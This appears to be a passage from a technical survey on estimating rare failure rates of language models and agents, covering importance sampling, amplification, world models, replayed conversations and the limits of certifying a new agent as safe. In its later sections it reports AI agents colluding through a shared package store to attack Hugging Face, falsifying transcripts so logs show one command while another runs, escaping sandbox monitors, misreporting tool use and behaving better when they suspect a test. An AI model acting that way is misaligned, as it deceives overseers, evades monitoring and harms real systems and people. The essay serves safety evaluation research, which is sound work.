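$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first term is large when failures are still rare under the proposal. χ² measures how much the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the mix under π, and is zero when they match. In the example, r is 1/2 and χ² is 0, which gives 1/100. It is fairly easy to make a model fail more often but much harder to keep χ² small, because χ² depends on failures that the evaluator may never have seen.

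### Searching for a proposal

Adaptive importance sampling starts with a rough proposal, runs it, shifts it towards the runs that failed, and repeats. This is hard to start when no runs fail. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) solved this by learning from earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often and whose failures indicate which situations are dangerous for the final version. In simulated driving and humanoid control, random testing could miss an agent's failures entirely, sometimes even with as much computing as the agent's training. The adaptive method found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days.

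Later work dealt with proposals that miss some failures. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) warned that a learned proposal can underestimate risk without any diagnostic showing it, and aimed for an upper bound on the failure probability instead. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained proposals that depend on the current state of a sequential system, and combined several to cover different ways the system can fail.

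Splitting avoids weights. It scores each run by how close it came to failure, keeps the closest tenth, generates new runs from those, and repeats. A one-in-10,000 event becomes four one-in-ten steps, which might take 4,000 runs in total. The method needs a way to compute the score. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns it from labelled examples and uses it to estimate how often users would talk a language model into breaking its rules. Its estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but those values were uncertain by about 28% either way. Splitting works poorly for failures that happen without a near miss first, since the runs that lead to them may be discarded in the early rounds.

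### From random inputs to random answers

Language models suit importance sampling because they compute the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) they produce, so the importance weights can be calculated exactly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, studies a simple version of the problem. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness was in the input.

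Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The true values came from about 4.3 billion model calls, but each method had only 65,536, in which plain sampling would almost never produce the chosen token. Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that favoured the token, then corrected for the search. These methods did better than plain sampling and generally better than two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity.

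Deployed models usually sample their words at random, so a fixed request has some probability of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues used this kind of probability in their forecasts, but mostly for one specific sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total probability of all answers that a language-model judge classifies as harmful.

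One study first showed how much a single test can miss by putting 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

Angell and colleagues make a proposal by shifting a model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They keep the result close to the original model by blending the two models' word probabilities and by letting the original finish each answer. They choose the strength of these adjustments on a tenth of the requests, preferring settings that assign high probability to the original's harmful answers.

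With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with plain counts from 10,000 samples. Across their tests, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and estimating probabilities near 0.0001 from 500 samples. The saving is believable, but the evidence is weak at 0.0001 because 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful answer on average. A count of one is consistent with any true probability from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. The comparison also left out requests with a count of zero, which would be more than a third of requests at this probability.

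The smallest estimates have no reference value to check them against. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-12}$. The model may really be that unlikely to answer, or the proposal may have produced only harmful answers that the original model would almost never give and missed the more likely ones. A thousand samples from the proposal can't distinguish these explanations.

Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request, rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 0.19. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk in deployment. They also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups, and predicting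 the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, whose true probabilities they could calculate. In most tests, the event was a model using a particular token at least once in its next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. To calculate the event's probability, they added up the token's probability at each step of an ordinary run until the token first appeared. On average, this sum equals the probability of the event, and every run contributes even if the token never appears. This gave reference values accurate to about 1%, even for the rarest events. The proposals didn't use this shortcut because it isn't available for events like "the agent deleted the database".

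Iterative Unalignment makes the proposal by retraining a copy of the model. The training objective rewards the copy for moving towards the event and penalises it for departing from the original, with a penalty that adjusts automatically to how uneven the importance weights have become. Unlike the earlier adaptive methods, it needs no examples of the event to start, because the reward can use the token's probability even when the token never appears.

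They tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For ten tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token GPT-2 outputs, the method needed about 1,100 runs of the proposal to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten. Plain sampling needed about 92 million runs. Retraining the copy takes far more compute than those 1,100 runs, but with all compute counted, the method was still about 950 times as efficient as plain sampling. Across all the accuracy levels and output lengths they plotted for tokens this rare, the average efficiency gain stayed above 800-fold.

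Yang and colleagues measure error in orders of magnitude and report the bound that 95% of repeated estimates stay within, which is much larger than the typical error. For the 60 rarest GPT-2 events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, this bound averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15, with 128 runs per estimate. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. Ordinary squared error would be misleading here because it can favour estimates close to zero, as it can with logs that contain no failures. For one extremely rare token, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet the method showed its greatest improvement when measured by squared error.

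The gains were much smaller for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in a set order, using the proposal was 35 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest case, including training. It was 11 times as efficient when the tokens could appear in any order, because the proposal then had six orders to cover. For the most common of these events, with a probability of 0.7%, training the proposal took about 150 times as much computation as sampling the original model.

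The 800-fold gain therefore applies to events for which the evaluator has an almost ideal training signal, the probability of the token itself. When the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding only the delete command. The proposal would then also produce attempts to delete data without the extra permissions, but these only waste runs, because they are not included in the final count. A training signal that omits some real failures is more harmful, because the proposal may then hardly ever produce them.

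Even a perfect estimate of this kind gives only the chance that the model issues the command from a given starting point. Whether the command destroys anything depends on permissions, backups and the rest of the system, and the model's word probabilities contain no information about these things.

### Measuring a failure that training has suppressed

A developer may only want to know whether safety training made a failure rarer, but plain counts can't show this if the rates before and after training are both tiny. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that found no cases of the target behaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that shows only that the rate is below about 0.11%.

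ALE compares the model's word probabilities before and after safety training and reverses the change, going past the original model until failures are common. A number α records how far it has gone, with −1 for the safer model, 0 for the original and positive values beyond that. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly a straight line. One batch of runs at strength α* then gives

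$$P(\alpha) \approx P(\alpha^*)\,e^{s(\alpha - \alpha^*)},$$

where s is the slope at α*. The same batch also supplies the slope. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing outputs, so its proportional rate of growth is the average of theirs, and the model's word probabilities give the growth rate of each failing output in the batch.

Suppose 12% of runs fail at a strength of 4.5 and the slope is 1.6. The estimated failure rate is then 0.00009 for the original model and 0.000018 for the safer one. Because the extrapolation is long, an error of 0.2 in the slope would change the original model's estimate by a factor of about 2.5. Too much amplification also bends the line, because the failure rate cannot exceed 100%. ALE chooses α* by measuring how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, which doesn't require labelling failures.

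Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code with known kinds of security flaw. They compared ALE's estimates of 41 failure rates, the lowest a few in 100,000, with an independent plain count, and 37 were within a factor of three. The comparison included only rates for which the plain count had found at least five failures, so the results don't show how well ALE works for rarer failures.

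They also compared extrapolation with reweighting. For single-line expressions, reweighting with a carefully chosen proposal was typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it needed about four times as many labelled runs. For whole functions, which can go wrong in several ways, reweighting sometimes failed badly.

### When the proposal misses a way of failing

Suppose an agent destroys a customer's backups with probability p = 0.0001, deleting them in one run in 100,000 and overwriting them in nine. The proposal deletes them in half its runs but overwrites them only as often as the original agent does. A batch of 100 runs from the proposal then contains about 50 deletions, each with a weight of 0.00002, and has a 99% chance of containing no overwriting. If it contains none, the estimate is about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value, with a reported standard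 error of about 10%. The true standard error is nearly a thousand times the reported one, because a single overwriting run would have a weight of 1 and raise the estimate to about 1%.

The 50 deletions have equal weights, so the effective sample size of the failing runs is 50, the maximum. Yang and colleagues use effective sample size to guide their training, but warn that it can stay high no matter how large the error from unseen failures is. The average weight was enough to detect missing coverage in earlier sections, but it does not help here. The missing runs lower it by only 0.00009, while it varies by about 0.1 by chance in a batch of this size, so detecting the gap would take about a billion runs.

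Reichherzer and colleagues saw the same thing in practice when they tested whole functions. The table gives six of their 12 results. Coverage is the share of failures in the plain count whose program also appeared among the amplified failures. The last two columns give each estimate divided by the plain count, so 1 is perfect agreement.

| Coverage | Plain count (failures seen) | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
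|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00012 (21) | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.00010 (5) | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.00008 (8) | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 0.0039 (20) | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 0.00019 (29) | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 99% | 0.029 (148) | 1.16 | 1.02 |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate was 77 times too low, and even the top of its 95% interval was about 50 times too low. In the second row, a single rare failure with a large weight probably made the estimate 11 times too high. Reweighting was accurate when coverage was nearly complete, but an evaluator can't know the coverage without the laborious plain count that the method is supposed to replace.

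Making failures more common doesn't fix this. In another experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues increased the amplification beyond the level ALE had chosen. The median error remained a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a slightly lower amplification, a single output had supplied 99% of the corresponding estimate, and that output didn't appear in the new batch.

Extrapolation did well in the first two rows, where reweighting failed. This is encouraging but hard to rely on, since the slope came from failing programs that were absent from the plain count of the safer model. In the third row, extrapolation was also too low, by a factor of eight. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but agreement wouldn't rule out a type of failure that neither accounts for.

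A standard precaution is to take some of the runs from π itself. If 10% of them come from π, no weight can exceed 10, so a missed failure can't produce an enormous error when it finally appears. However, the protection against an unknown way of failing is then about as weak as in plain sampling. If 1,000 such runs contain no overwriting, the upper limit on its probability is 3 × 10/1,000, or 3%. (Angell and colleagues blend the two models at every word, which also prevents infinite weights, but that limit grows exponentially with the length of the answer.)

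The estimate is therefore best understood as the probability of the kinds of failure that the proposal produced. An estimate that is already too high is a good reason to reject a policy, but a low one is much weaker evidence for approving it, unless the evaluator has another reason to believe the proposal covers every important way of failing.

### Errors by the judge, and real harm

Importance sampling estimates how often the judge flags a failure, which may differ from how often failures occur. If the true rate is 0.0001 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, the estimate will be about 0.0011 even with unlimited data.

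False alarms can also ruin the estimate from a small batch. In the earlier example with a 50% failure rate, real failures had a weight of 0.0002 and safe runs had a weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one safe run in a batch of 100 would add 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true probability. Such a run is easy to find because its weight is 10,000 times that of a real failure, so an evaluator should check the flagged runs with the largest weights by hand.

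Missed failures leave no such trace. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could behave harmfully in ways its judge doesn't detect. Even an automated test used as the judge can make more ordinary mistakes. Reichherzer and colleagues found that one test in a published security benchmark rejected some programs that had loaded a file safely but failed to handle an error. All the failures in the plain counts for the second and third rows of the table were of this kind, so those rates of about one in 10,000 measure missing error handling rather than the security flaw the test was meant to detect.

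Producing failures on purpose also creates a model that is more dangerous than the one under evaluation. Reichherzer and colleagues point out that anyone able to run ALE already has the less safe of the two models, but ALE goes past that model to versions that fail even more often. The risk is small for short pieces of code that nobody uses, but much greater for an agent with real tools, because the sandbox has to contain a system altered to misbehave in perhaps half its runs. In the example with p = 0.0001, amplified sampling would cause fewer failures than plain sampling for the same accuracy, about 50 instead of 100. But if the failure is an escape from the sandbox, even one is too many, and the evaluator would have to test for a less severe failure instead.

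### Estimating without finding an example

The Alignment Research Center is interested in tiny probabilities because of the same problem of failures that nobody has found. Wu and Hilton argue that a very rare input that causes a failure still matters because an attacker, or a change in how people use the model, could make it common. Importance sampling has to find such inputs before it can weight them, so it is at least as hard as searching for attacks. Training a model on the failures found this way is essentially adversarial training, which developers already do. If developers could instead estimate the probability of failure from the model's internal workings, they could train the model to reduce that estimate, which might also remove failures that no search had found.

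In their best attempt, they record the model's internal activations on n ordinary inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. They then combine every first part with every second part to get n² artificial records, and estimate the probability as the fraction that would lead to the rare output. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts may not be.

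*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested this method against a new one on the same models and tokens. The new method applies splitting to the internal activations, moving them step by step towards the region that produces the rare output. It makes its own assumption, that the activations follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution.

Which method does better depends on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton had used a score called the Itakura–Saito loss,

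$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

which penalises an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 and one ten times too high by 1.4. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates by a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator in practice wouldn't have those. Parulekar and Liu's score gives zero a large but finite penalty, and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

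When the two kinds of error counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older activation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did best because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for those tokens, which probably explains why it looks worse here than in Wu and Hilton's results.

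The score is also "proper", meaning that an evaluator who is unsure of p gets the best expected score by reporting the average of its possible values. Suppose p is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in a million. The average is about 0.00005, or about 50 expected failures in a million runs. An evaluator minimising expected squared error on a logarithmic scale would report the geometric mean, which is 0.00001, or 10 failures. Errors in orders of magnitude are useful for comparing methods, as Yang and colleagues do, but an evaluator who minimised them on average would tend to understate the expected harm.

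The evidence for estimating without examples is still limited to small models, random strings of tokens and single-token outputs. Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 paper by a group that includes Hilton and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Its method estimates the average output of certain neural networks without sampling, and can be more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, including for some rare events. Those networks are untrained, with random weights and normally distributed inputs, so their internal activity is far easier to describe mathematically than a trained language model's.

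## What the estimates can and cannot say about dangerous AI actions

Nobody can yet determine a trained agent's failure rate by inspecting its internal workings, but a developer who wants to release a new agent will probably have logs from the old one. Suppose a developer has logs of 10 million sessions of agent A (the logging policy β), none of which ended in catastrophe, and must decide whether to replace it with agent B (the target policy π) for the next 100 million sessions.

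If a log contains no catastrophes, the only upper limit it supports on their probability is the zero-failure limit of 3W/n, where W is the largest weight a session can have and n is the number of logged sessions. With W = 100 and 10 million sessions, the limit is 3 × 100/10,000,000 = 0.00003. A catastrophe probability that high would mean about 3,000 catastrophes in 100 million sessions.

The developer could get the same limit from 100,000 clean sessions of B itself. To lower the limit to one expected catastrophe in 100 million sessions using A's log alone, the developer would need 30 billion clean sessions.

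A W of 100 is also a generous assumption, since 50 actions with ratios of 1.1 are already enough to exceed it.

### Whether anyone recorded the probabilities

For a language-model agent, an action is a piece of text, such as a shell command, an email or a few hundred lines of code. *InterQ-RL* (2026) gives the exact weight of a session, which is the product of the probability ratios for every token the agent wrote in it.

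A developer can store A's probabilities while A generates text. Recovering them later requires the same model, prompt and sampling settings, and Liu and colleagues list closed services, deleted model versions and hidden rules for splitting text into tokens as the usual obstacles. Many services also use sampling settings that exclude a model's least likely tokens. This can break coverage, because A then has exactly zero probability of producing those tokens.

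Even with perfect records, the weights can require far more sessions than a developer could log. Suppose the agent writes 20,000 tokens in a session. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the number of logged sessions needed is roughly the exponential of the average log weight under B. Ten million sessions are enough for an average log weight of about 16, or 0.0008 per token, which is the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52% of the time. If the average were 0.01 per token, the developer would need about $10^{87}$ sessions.

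Liu and colleagues measured the spread of session weights for real agents on four benchmarks. When they replaced half of the tested agent's actions with random ones, the weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

### Grouping actions

Much of that spread is unrelated to danger, since two agents can word the same harmless command differently. The developer can sort actions into groups, such as reading a file, deleting a file and sending a message, and use the ratio of group probabilities instead. Suppose a session has 50 actions, each from one of two groups, and A chooses the groups equally often while B chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. The average log weight is then about 1, so by the same rule about 3 sessions are needed instead of $10^{87}$.

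Grouping actions biases the estimate for B, because grouped weights give correct results for a hybrid agent that chooses each kind of action as often as B would but carries it out the way A would. If A deletes only temporary files and B sometimes deletes backups, the hybrid deletes only temporary files. Every grouped weight could be 1, giving a limit of 3 in 10 million, even if B destroys a customer's data in one session out of 100.

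For a single decision, the amount by which grouping lowers the estimated catastrophe probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(w, H \mid \text{group})\big],$$

where w is the weight of the exact text and H is 1 if a catastrophe follows and 0 otherwise. The covariance is positive when B prefers the more dangerous actions within a group. Finer groups shrink this bias and bring back the large weights. Giving backups their own group removes the error in the example, but A never used that group, so the weight is infinite. The developer also has to think of the distinction before seeing anything go wrong.

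### Actions A never took

A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so coverage often holds technically. But if A would delete the backups only once in a trillion sessions, 10 million sessions will almost certainly contain no example, so in practice the data are no more useful than if A would never delete them.

New agents do fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations and added monitoring. OpenAI attributes the failures to persistence, which gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If A gives up after 50 attempts and B continues for 5,000, the log has nothing comparable to most of B's session,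 even if it includes every individual command.

### Whether the harm would have been visible

No one has noticed any harm in the developer's 10 million sessions, but some may have been missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of a missed incident. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and found three. In August 2026 it found a fourth, dating from January, in transcripts that the scan had left out. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

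If the developer's search finds only a fraction s of catastrophes, the limit becomes 3W/(sn). Missing half of them doubles the limit from 3,000 catastrophes to 6,000. Delayed harm also raises the limit. Suppose a flaw that A plants in a customer's code takes three months to cause damage, and 80% of the log is newer than that. Only 2 million sessions are then old enough to count as clean, and the limit rises to 15,000.

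Detection may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the institute's tests. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without alerting a monitor that read only its actions in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all runs for Mythos 5.2.

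The record of actions can be false, in which case an importance weight may be computed for an action the agent never took. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR examined about 1,300 of their transcripts and reported that in about 7% of them, agents had made the transcript show one command while the system ran another (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR saw only small-scale tests of this trick, but couldn't rule out that it had missed better-hidden cases.

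### Running B in a learned world

A simulator avoids importance weights. The developer trains it on A's log to imitate how websites and tools respond, then runs B in it. Liu and colleagues built a simulator of this kind, called a world model, for language-model agents. It represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of numbers. It generates the next observation by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, based on the session so far and the agent's last action. Generating the whole observation at once avoids the errors that accumulate when a model writes a page token by token. A small adapter, fitted to each agent, converts the numbers into a form the agent can read. The agent then acts, and this repeats until the model predicts that the session is over. Another component predicts the rewards, and the estimate is the average total reward over many simulated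 sessions.

The four benchmarks involve looking up answers to questions, doing science experiments in one text game, doing household tasks in another, and shopping on a simulated website. Liu and colleagues made five versions of each tested agent by replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its actions with random ones. They trained the world model only on other agents' sessions.

Across six configurations, the average rank correlation between estimated and true performance was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. Plain reweighting averaged −0.61. Dividing by the sum of the weights raised the average to 0.48, but Liu and colleagues attribute some of that method's high scores to ties, which occurred when weights were so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

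This was a fairly easy test, because agents that act at random more often usually do worse, and five of the six configurations had only five versions to rank. Guessing the order of five versions at random gives a correlation of 0.9 or better one time in 24. The sixth configuration had ten versions, made from two agents, and its correlation was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a good ranking doesn't make the absolute values right. They give no overall error bound and did not test agents whose behaviour lies entirely outside the log.

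The world model's steering is especially worrying for catastrophes, because it favours new observations in which the tested agent, B, would probably choose the same action as the logged agent, A. Suppose two web pages, each with two buttons, are equally likely to appear. On the first, A and B each press the same button with probability 0.9. On the second, A presses one button with probability 0.9 and B presses the other with probability 0.9. Their choices match with probability 0.82 on the first page and 0.18 on the second. At full strength, the steering shows the first page 82% of the time and the second 18%, instead of showing them equally often. B therefore meets situations where it would act differently from A less often than it should, and a new danger is most likely to arise in those situations.

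The paper states that full-strength steering recovers B's behaviour exactly. Its formula multiplies by B's action probabilities without dividing by A's, so this is true only if A's actions are equally probable in every session. Steering does seem to help with ranking, since removing it lowered the correlation on the shopping benchmark from 0.90 to 0.30.

Better steering would not add outcomes that are missing from the log. If nobody in the log ever deleted the backups, the world model will still produce some observation after a deletion, probably one that resembles the response to other deletions. Its reward predictor has not been trained on a catastrophe either. A simulator built on a large pretrained model would have been trained on text about how deleting backups can be disastrous, but that training would not reveal whether this customer has another copy.

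### Letting B continue A's conversations

The closest real example of the A and B decision comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the new model writes each reply itself, there are no weights to compute, but the method assumes that the new model will meet roughly the same situations as the old one.

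The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Predicted and actual misbehaviour rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, the method scored no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same.

GPT-5.4's largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test setup and the live service, which engineers can reduce. If the setup had matched the live service exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

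Agents are harder to replay because one reply may involve hundreds of tool calls, and making those calls on live systems could cause the harm being studied. To replay OpenAI employees' coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, giving it the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

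If the developer had B write one randomly chosen action in each of A's 10 million sessions, and every action were harmless, the limit would be 3 in 10 million per action. For a session of 50 actions, the limit would be 50 times higher, at 0.000015, or 1,500 catastrophes in 100 million sessions. This is half the earlier figure and requires no assumption about W, but it does assume that the simulated tools reveal a catastrophe when one happens and that B's sessions resemble A's. Williams and colleagues warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is about 10%.

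### When sessions fail together

All of these limits treat sessions as separate trials, which they clearly were not in the Hugging Face attack. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave each other messages through a shared store of software packages. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them. Of the 533 agents already established on the board, over 90% joined the attack.

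One agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers, another posted a working version of the attack, and hundreds then switched to it, so the 700 failures are much closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. An analyst who treated them as independent failures among, say, 20,000 agents would report a rate of 3.5%, give or take 0.25 percentage points. The relative standard error is about 4% for 700 independent failures but about 100% for a single event, so the next batch might contain no attackers or several thousand.

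Statisticians describe this loss with the correlation ρ between sessions in the same group. For n sessions in groups of m, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 10 million sessions come in groups of 1,000, a correlation of 0.1 within groups reduces the effective sample size to about 99,000, and a correlation of 1 reduces it to 10,000. In the second case, even a clean log from B itself would not bring the upper limit below 3 in 10,000.

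Reweighting does far worse, because when agents influence one another, the trajectory is the history of the whole group, and its weight is the product of all the members' weights. With 1,000 members and a cap of 100 on each member's weight, the cap for the group is $10^{2000}$. And if A's sessions never found a way to communicate, the log contains no group behaviour to reweight.

The developer can block the channels between agents and count batches instead of sessions as trials. Both measures are sensible, but OpenAI had also intended its agents to be isolated, so blocking the channels may not work. Counting batches would remove most of the developer's 10 million trials.

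### When the agent suspects a test

Any trial of B also relies on B acting the same way after release. 凤凰网 reports that in one pre-release test by UK AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. A model that considers this may still act the same way, and there is little public evidence about how often its behavior changes.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a small experiment with a task that tempts models to take a shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one environment. Still, an evaluator who saw only the 7% would underestimate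 the rate without the added line by a factor of about five.

Anthropic's audits linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. The objection seems worth pressing, because a certificate requires that estimate. Suppose B suspects a test in 96% of trials and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Then only 4% of the clean trials are evidence about its behaviour after release, and 100,000 clean trials give a limit of 0.00075 instead of 0.00003.

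Using real logs partly solves the problem of models recognizing tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of sessions from traditional evaluations and 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones. Evaluators can also directly measure how well a model distinguishes tests from deployment, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) do in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

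### The case for using the estimates

People who find these estimates useful can point out that a developer often needs to know only which of two candidate replacements is safer, not whether B is safe. Errors that affect both candidates equally cancel out in that comparison. The world model's rank correlation of 0.82 and the 84% success rate in predicting the direction of change support this use.

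Both results concern average performance or fairly common misbehaviour, not catastrophes. The developer can do better by ranking the candidates on known precursors of catastrophe, such as how often each tries to use credentials it was not given.

The argument for vetoing is stronger. To veto B, the developer has to show that its catastrophe probability is above some tolerance, while certifying B means showing that the probability is below it. When the tolerance is small, certifying takes far more evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. A single failure would have been enough to put the rate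 on that task above 0.1%. If all 43 runs had been clean, they would have shown only that the rate was below about 7%, and certifying a rate of one in a million takes 3 million clean runs.

The developer can also use a log without catastrophes to help justify a veto. B would face the same opening requests as A, so the developer can take those requests from A's log and measure how likely B is to respond with a command that engineers know to be irreversible. The rare-output methods in the previous section can measure even small probabilities. If the average probability across these requests is 0.0001, then p is at least 0.0001, and the developer can expect at least 10,000 disasters in 100 million sessions. This calculation uses no importance weights and works for any failure the developer can name in advance.

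The evaluation differed from ordinary use in ways that somewhat weaken the case against B, because UK AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking task, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. It is a weaker defence that B misbehaved only because it thought the test was unreal. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation.

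A mistaken veto would probably do only modest harm here, because the developer keeps A. A has logged 10 million sessions with no recorded catastrophe, which puts its catastrophe probability below 3 in 10 million, or fewer than 30 expected catastrophes in the next 100 million sessions. This bound assumes that conditions stay the same and that the log would have shown the harm.

### The case against certifying safety

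Certifying B as safe requires every assumption to hold at once, whereas one well-established failure can justify vetoing it. Suppose the developer runs 100,000 trials of B without observing a catastrophe, which gives an upper limit of 0.00003 on the probability of catastrophe per session. If the developer would notice only half of all catastrophes, the limit rises to 0.00006. If B is also five times as dangerous after release as in tests, the limit is 0.0003, or up to 30,000 catastrophes in 100 million sessions. The trials measure neither the share of catastrophes noticed nor the increase in danger after release, and correlation between sessions would raise the limit further.

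Adding more of A's sessions doesn't improve the estimates for actions that A would never take. Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own method. They expect that even oversampling risky cases and correcting for it afterwards won't be enough when a new model's abilities create dangers that old conversations don't bring out.

Supporters of certification can fairly reply that the developer can reduce some of these problems by restricting B. It can have B copy A wherever B would otherwise take an action missing from the log, or put a filter between B and its tools, as in the methods described earlier. The certificate then covers a system that stays closer to the logged data. But the developer may have built B largely to do things A could not, and if it blocks all of them, it has little reason to release B.

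Supporters can also propose a gradual release, in which each clean stage justifies a larger one. This is a good plan for harm that the developer can detect quickly and undo, and it is much easier than estimating a tiny probability from A's log. But if the harm is irreversible, the developer may discover the danger only by causing a catastrophe. If p is 0.00003, a first stage of 100,000 sessions has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the developer will accept at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe in 100 million sessions, p must be no higher than one in 10 billion. Showing that directly would take 30 billion clean sessions of B, which is 300 times as many as the developer plans to run.
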